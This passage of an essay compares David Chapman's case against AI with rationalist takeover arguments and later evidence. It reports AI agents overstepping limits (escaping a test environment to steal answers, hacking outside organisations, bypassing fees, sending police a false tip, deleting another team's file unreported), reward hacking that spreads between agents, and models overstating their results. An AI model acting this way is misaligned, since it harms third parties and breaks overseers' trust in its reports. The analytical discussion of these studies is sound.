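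Mooglebook's income depends on its recommender, so a manager who tried to switch it off would probably soon be replaced by one who wouldn't. Politicians who might force the company to act need it to reach voters. Chapman concludes that it may already be too late to shut down the systems that could destroy civilisation. According to the November 2023 notes in *Fluidity*, which Chapman (2023) shares with his narrator, current AI poses "apocalyptic risks even without further technology development".

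Chapman extends the story with text generators, which can write the inflammatory material as well as select it. They provoke people into political activism that ends in a world war. He then explains that he made the details absurd on purpose. He also cites "Sort by Controversial", a short story by Scott Alexander about a program that generates statements designed to cause as much argument as possible. Its makers try one out and are soon fighting bitterly, because each side finds the answer too obvious to discuss.

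Mooglebook is persuasive as a story about control. Every part of it existed in 2023, and it shows how a system with no intentions could change what millions of people do. The step from angry people to a collapsed society is much weaker. On the discussion site MetaFilter, where chavenet (2025) posted the book under the heading *Moderate apocalypses*, one commenter said that Chapman had an "overly-online view of human behavior", underestimated how well people adapt and avoided asking how likely his scenarios were. Another objected to his counting shop recommendations and web advertising as AI. Chapman could reply to the second commenter that the label doesn't matter if the harm is real. The first commenter is harder to answer, because Chapman is asking people to give up a technology and they will want to know how likely the disaster is.

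### What he wants people to do

Chapman writes that people have come up with a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible scenarios in which AI turns out badly, and none in which it turns out well. He concludes that we should shut AI down unless someone finds a specific beneficial path and good reason to trust it. He makes an exception for systems built for particular technical jobs, which he thinks are probably useful and safe.

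Chapman recommends seven kinds of action. Two would drain the pools of power: ending digital surveillance, and making computers secure by design, with laws to require it. He also wants people to mistrust machine learning, and researchers to do the neglected scientific and engineering work that would show what the systems are doing. He asks individuals to resist artificial ideologies. The last two are to recognise that AI is probably already doing more harm than good, and to give it a bad public image.

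Chapman recommends bad publicity for AI as a way to reduce its funding. According to Play Podcasts' *Fluidity*, another collection of Arnold's notes, he argued that most of the money for AI research came from the advertising industry, which may have been paying mainly to improve its image. If AI became embarrassing, the industry would have no reason to fund it. This argument was about the companies of 2023, and it gets weaker as companies earn more by selling AI itself.

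Chapman also addressed the best reason for building powerful AI, that it might speed up medicine and other sciences. He answered that science was slow largely because institutions obstructed it, and that people already knew how to speed it up. He suggested studying what exceptional scientists do differently and encouraging the small, unusually creative groups that tend to produce breakthroughs. He thought proposals to speed up progress by having AI automate experiments were mistaken. If he was right, society would lose little by stopping AI, so his case for a shutdown depends partly on a prediction about science.

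### Gradient Dissent

*Gradient Dissent*, the technical companion to the book, explains why Chapman doesn't expect engineers to fix the current systems. He calls neural networks expensive, poorly understood, "unfixably unreliable", deceptive, hungry for data and limited in what they can do. He also thinks words like "neural" mislead people by suggesting that the networks work like brains. He calls this way of talking "backpropaganda", after backpropagation, the calculation used to work out how to nudge a network's numbers.

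His best example is image recognition. Chapman argues that a program that labels a photograph "leopard" mostly checks for a vast number of simple surface patterns at once, rather than recognising the animal's shape. He links to a 2015 blog post about a sofa with a leopard-print cover, which programs of the time labelled as a big cat. They had looked reliable because, in the photographs used to test them, leopard spots nearly always came with a leopard. Chapman calls networks deceptive because they can get the right answers for a reason that will fail elsewhere. The MetaFilter commenter who disliked his broad use of "AI" complained that he was attributing cunning to mathematics, but a network can mislead people in this way without any cunning.

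Chapman doesn't think this ignorance is inevitable. The image work persuaded him that researchers can find out which steps a trained network follows to do a particular task, and he thinks safety most needs this kind of understanding. He complains that the field mostly studies what happens during training instead, and that few of its experiments test a hypothesis. He also suggests that different methods might produce better text generators than ChatGPT, then asks whether that would be good or bad. His own argument makes this hard to answer, because a more reliable system would make fewer mistakes but might also be more powerful.

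### How LessWrong received the book

Readers on LessWrong were friendlier than one would expect from the earlier quarrels over Bayesianism. One said that the Mooglebook chapters hadn't fully convinced him but had moved him a good way toward Chapman's view. Another, in a short review, shared Chapman's doubts about microscopic machines and liked that he treats AI as a consumer hazard. The reviewer pointed out that consumer protection has won many fights and that people can take part in it without being able to do alignment theory, the study of how to make an AI pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

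The same reviewer thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss that theory as abstract and unconcerned with plausibility. The dismissal might help him reach readers who are put off by extreme pessimism, but the reviewer didn't want to win them over by distorting the facts. The complaint is fair, because Chapman demands a specific safe path, which is what alignment researchers are trying to find. If he thinks they are looking in the wrong place, he has to engage with their work to show it.

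A third reader flatly rejected the claim that nobody had described a good outcome. He put some hope in the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds studying the same world will arrive at much the same concepts. An AI might then already have something like our concept of a person or of harm, which would make it easier to tell it what we want. He also noted that predictions of catastrophe have a poor record, and that LessWrong attracts people who already expect AI to arrive soon and matter enormously. Chapman could reply that a hopeful hypothesis isn't yet a path to a good outcome that anyone should trust, so they disagree partly about what counts as a scenario.

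Others doubted that the middle-sized disasters were the most likely. One of them added that only a huge disaster short of extinction could create the political will for a ban. Someone else thought a ban would fail anyway, because each developer has a reason to race if AI will be so important. A reader then asked how racing could be rational for someone it will probably kill. Most people, including most developers, would survive Chapman's scenarios, so those scenarios don't give developers that reason not to race.

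### Chapman in 2026

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recounts that some of OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. Chapman wrote about AI risk again after this incident, in the 2026 newsletter post "Preventing AI risks: moderate, immoderate, micro", listed in Reletter's *Meaningness*. He says that the incident "re-polarized" the debate about AI safety, and complains that a public debate has room for only two opinions.

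In other posts from the same year, he takes the extreme outcomes more seriously. In the book, he had criticised stories about superintelligence for treating the future as either infinitely good or infinitely bad. He granted that both were possible but said nobody could reason about them or act toward them, and he preferred to think about messy futures that people could influence. In "Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe", he writes that superintelligent AI "may well cause Doom", or may bring about a eucatastrophe, a sudden turn that averts disaster, and solve all our problems. He now asks what life would mean after the good outcome. In another post, he describes people as stuck in an unsatisfactory relation to rationality, and says that AI may soon let most of them escape to something better or force them into something worse.

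None of this contradicts his demand for a shutdown, because in 2023 he asked for a specific, trustworthy path, not just a possible good ending. The book also invited readers to imagine futures they would like, though he preferred imperfect ones to one in which superintelligence solves everything. He has also noticed how capable AI systems have become. In a post on whether mathematics is interesting, he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced many AI-assisted solutions to important problems, some of which top mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

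### Rao, Smith and Worley

Other postrationalists had reached quite different conclusions before ChatGPT appeared. Venkatesh Rao called fears of AI "not even wrong" in the subtitle of his essay "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism" (August 2022). He argues that people take a human trait they can't define, such as sentience or general intelligence, and imagine a machine with vastly more of it, which makes no sense if nobody can say what the trait is. He thinks a machine would need to experience a world and live in it to deserve those fears, and that text prediction alone doesn't provide this. He still expects AI to be dangerous in the way other powerful technologies are.

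Like Rao, Chapman thinks the words in "artificial general intelligence" mislead people. But he takes their vagueness as a reason to worry about other kinds of system, while Rao takes it as a reason to worry less. The rationalists can also avoid most of Rao's objection by defining a superintelligence by what it can do, since the machine Yudkowsky and Soares describe doesn't need an inner life to defeat humanity.

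Rao later became an enthusiastic user of AI, and he plainly isn't recommending a boycott. In *Terms of Centaur Service*, apparently from spring 2025, he says that he has tripled his rate of posting, with three AI-assisted posts to every unassisted one, and advises readers who can't keep up to have an AI help them read. In a later newsletter, *Revenge of the Dilettantes*, he jokingly describes his friends as "all-in on transforming themselves into AI-augmented transhuman monsters".

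Michael Valentine Smith, who helped found CFAR, focused on people's fear of AI rather than on AI itself. In "Here's the exit", posted on LessWrong in November 2022, he argued that some readers were addicted to a feeling of doom. He said their bodies were already stressed and their minds had found a story big enough to justify it. AI could be that story, in his account, because the danger is enormous and nobody knows how to end it. Thinking about it then prolongs the stress, which makes it harder to think. He advised these readers to stop, rest and deal with the fear as a bodily condition before returning to the question. He did not argue that AI is safe. In March 2022, he had written in "We're already in AI takeoff" that ideas spreading from person to person already behave like hostile superintelligences, which is similar to Chapman's view of artificial ideologies.

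Rationalists answered that a person's reasons for being afraid are not evidence of whether the danger is real. They also objected that Smith was diagnosing strangers, many of whom worked on AI risk calmly, and that a reader who denied being hooked could easily seem to confirm the diagnosis. Smith's advice may still be good for someone who is exhausted and frightened, and a rationalist can take it without changing their estimate of the risk.

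Worley is the closest of the three to the LessWrong position. He takes alignment seriously as a technical problem, but thinks many researchers make it harder by holding hidden positivist assumptions, which roughly means that they treat human values as plain facts that can be measured. In his paper "Robustness to Fundamental Uncertainty in AGI Alignment", first circulated in 2018, he argued that researchers should make as few philosophical assumptions as they can, and choose those least likely to make a bad approach look safe, because trusting a bad approach may help cause a catastrophe, while rejecting a good one only loses some time. If nobody knows whether there are moral facts, for example, a design shouldn't rely on the AI discovering them. Worley supports this rule by saying that alignment outcomes cluster at total success and total disaster, whereas Chapman thinks most of the danger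 lies in between.

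## Where the views part and what the evidence shows

Chapman, Yudkowsky and Soares would all stop the development of powerful AI, but they disagree about where the danger comes from and so about what to guard against. Chapman made most of his case in 2023. Since then, companies have released AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and researchers have measured some of the behaviour that both sides could only guess at before.

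### Whether catastrophe needs an AI with goals of its own

Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster from a machine that pursues goals nobody gave it, while Chapman thinks machines can ruin a society without having any goals.

Agents do sometimes go beyond their instructions. In July 2026 Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during cyberattack exercises, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic later altered one transcript to give the model better reason to think its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. But Anthropic concluded that the models never did anything except try to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid the evidence.

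Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, accessed data restricted by a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, though it was assessing its own product.

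Getting around a fee is the kind of persistence that Yudkowsky and Soares say training strengthens. The best-known of the form cases fits Chapman better, because the model needed no goal beyond its assigned job. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a false tip.

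Companies' reports of incidents don't show how common such behaviour is. The security startup Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including rates of "reward hacking", which means cheating to complete a task. For each of 20 models, it lists the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. He also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

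The spread between models gives some support to MacAskill's point about testing and retraining, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept tests on weaker systems as evidence about stronger ones. Low scores may also be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. All five models it tested cheated. When the institute asked them about it afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

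Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% did. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later on a new problem with an empty record (70%, against 32% of those who had seen nothing). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

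This looks more like Chapman's artificial ideologies than like a hostile mind. The agents had no common purpose, and the cheat spread because each one copied what it saw. A developer who checked each agent alone would have missed most of it.

None of these results shows an agent with a goal that outlasts its task. To find one, researchers would need to catch a model pursuing the same unrequested goal across unrelated tasks, and the evidence would be stronger if the model were hiding it. If they keep looking and don't find one, that will still be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, for the same reason.

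### Harm without a hostile machine

Some alignment researchers have meanwhile moved toward Chapman's position. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. They say economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But they think these systems' dependence on human work matters more, though it is less visible. A government funded by taxes on its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. Governments funded by oil revenue have less reason to care about their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from governments funded by taxes on AI companies.

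Competition drives the change. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from other states. The usual checks may also fail together. If AI takes most jobs, for example, a government could support everyone with payments, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning each system separately wouldn't prevent it.

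Chapman's Mooglebook works in much the same way, since managers and politicians who resist it lose their positions. But Mooglebook still depends on people to click on advertisements and make videos, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when nobody needs people for anything. They accept the kind of cause Chapman describes but expect something much worse than his medium-sized disasters, because they think the loss would be permanent and could end in extinction.

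The paper by Kulveit and colleagues offers an argument and historical analogies, but it doesn't measure the process they fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this paper and a similar one, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while human influence declines. A society that was losing jobs and votes to machines might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the growing power of AI companies would make interrupting it harder, but they can't show that it would be impossible.

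There is better evidence on one link in Chapman's chain, the power of machines to change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of methods would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

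One part of the study closely resembles a small Mooglebook. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. Across the open models that received this treatment, the share of accurate claims fell by about two percentage points, although nobody had asked for less accuracy. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better.

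Other results fit Chapman's story less well. Mooglebook depends on outrage and on learning what holds each user's attention, but in the experiments, tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, and some of the psychological techniques did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. The experiments tested conversations, though, and a feed that chooses among other people's posts may work differently. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would sit through long political discussions with a chatbot unless someone paid them. Newer systems are probably more persuasive, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now does better than skilled human persuaders. Even so, moving opinions in a survey is a much smaller effect than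 causing institutions to collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that could narrow the disagreement. They would track AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from machines. If these rose for years while voters and consumers kept getting what they wanted, the argument would be seriously weakened. Testing Chapman's version also requires checking whether institutions decline faster in places with more exposure to recommender systems than in similar places with less.

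### Whether anyone can put a probability on doom

Rationalists think that anyone deciding what to do about AI has to estimate the danger, while Chapman wrote in 2023 that nobody could reason about the extreme outcomes at all.

The estimates certainly differ. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a reply to their book on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of doom at 2.6%. He got there by splitting the catastrophe into five steps and multiplying:

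0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

He thought there was a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents. If they did, he gave a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to make the agents safe, and a 30% chance that more deliberate methods would fail too. He then gave a 40% chance that no alarming near miss would get people to stop in time, and an 80% chance that the AI could then defeat humanity.

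Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim only about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so a fair comparison leaves out the first number. That raises the critic's figure only to 2.9%. The rest of the gap comes from the other four steps. Someone who gave each of them 90% would get 66%, and reaching 96% would take about 99% for each. Both sides can agree on the multiplication. They disagree about the premises, above all about whether training can produce a safe system, so the spread in their estimates doesn't show a flaw in probability theory.

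Chapman would question where the five steps came from, not the multiplication, and Yudkowsky partly agrees with him. He has warned against what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster makes almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. In his example, Nate Silver listed six hurdles in 2015 between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who clears three hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chances at the fourth should go up. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. The 2.6% estimate, for instance, covers a takeover by misaligned AI but not the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

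*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people with opposed views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. Discussion changed neither side's estimate much. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Yet when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would do serious harm and what kind of harm it would be. That is easier to describe as a difference in premises than as a failure of formal reasoning, though the participants' inability to persuade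 each other gives Chapman some support.

Rationalists can reply that people still have to make a decision even if they refuse to give a number. A government that allows a company to build a superintelligence is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept, whether or not it has estimated that risk. A rough estimate can still be useful. Even 2.6% of the world's population is about 200 million people, so the critic's number is high enough to justify a large effort to prevent the harm. It may not be high enough to justify giving up everything AI could do, and that decision depends heavily on whether the true figure is nearer 3% or 95%.

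Chapman relies on estimates of probability too, though without numbers. He thinks medium-sized disasters are more likely than extinction. Such a ranking is often enough to decide what to work on first. But he also asks society to abandon a technology, and people can't tell from a ranking of its dangers whether they outweigh its benefits.

The different premises imply forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a method that makes one model safe still works on the next, or whether a serious near miss leads governments to act. People can score these forecasts, though no one will ever be able to score a forecast of human extinction. If one side's forecasts kept proving more accurate, its estimate of extinction risk would deserve more trust.

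### Whether AI can speed up science

In *Better without AI*, Chapman predicted that AI would probably not do much for science, because institutions hold research back more than a lack of intelligence does.

In November 2026, two results made the first half of this hard to defend, at least for mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, which by his account far outpaced him near the end. Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that on most random inputs a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question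 About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run.

Mathematics is a poor place to test whether institutions are the main obstacle, because a mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or ethics approval. Checking a proof can also be faster now. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and were still only 99% certain it was correct. Alpöge's proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. So AI succeeded where institutions had little power to get in the way, as one would expect from Chapman's theory. Both results also came from companies rather than universities, and he had recommended small, unusual groups as the source of breakthroughs.

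The proofs count more strongly against another part of his case, his argument that society would lose little by stopping AI. He made an exception for systems built for particular technical jobs, but Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and chats with the public. The system that settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture ran on an Anthropic model too. A shutdown on Chapman's terms would probably have prevented both proofs.

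Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a limit that has little to do with institutions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, which the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it. The models lacked good ideas, or the judgement to pick them out, and no committee or funding agency was holding them back. This supports Chapman's conclusion about AI, but not the reason he gave for it.

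Medicine would be a better test, because a new drug has to pass through laboratories, clinical trials and regulators. Researchers could compare how long each stage takes for projects that use AI heavily and for similar projects that don't. If AI produced good candidates much faster but patients waited just as long for the treatment, Chapman would be right about where the delay is. If AI also designed trials that needed fewer patients or failed less often, more intelligence would speed up the part of research that he thought only better institutions could fix.
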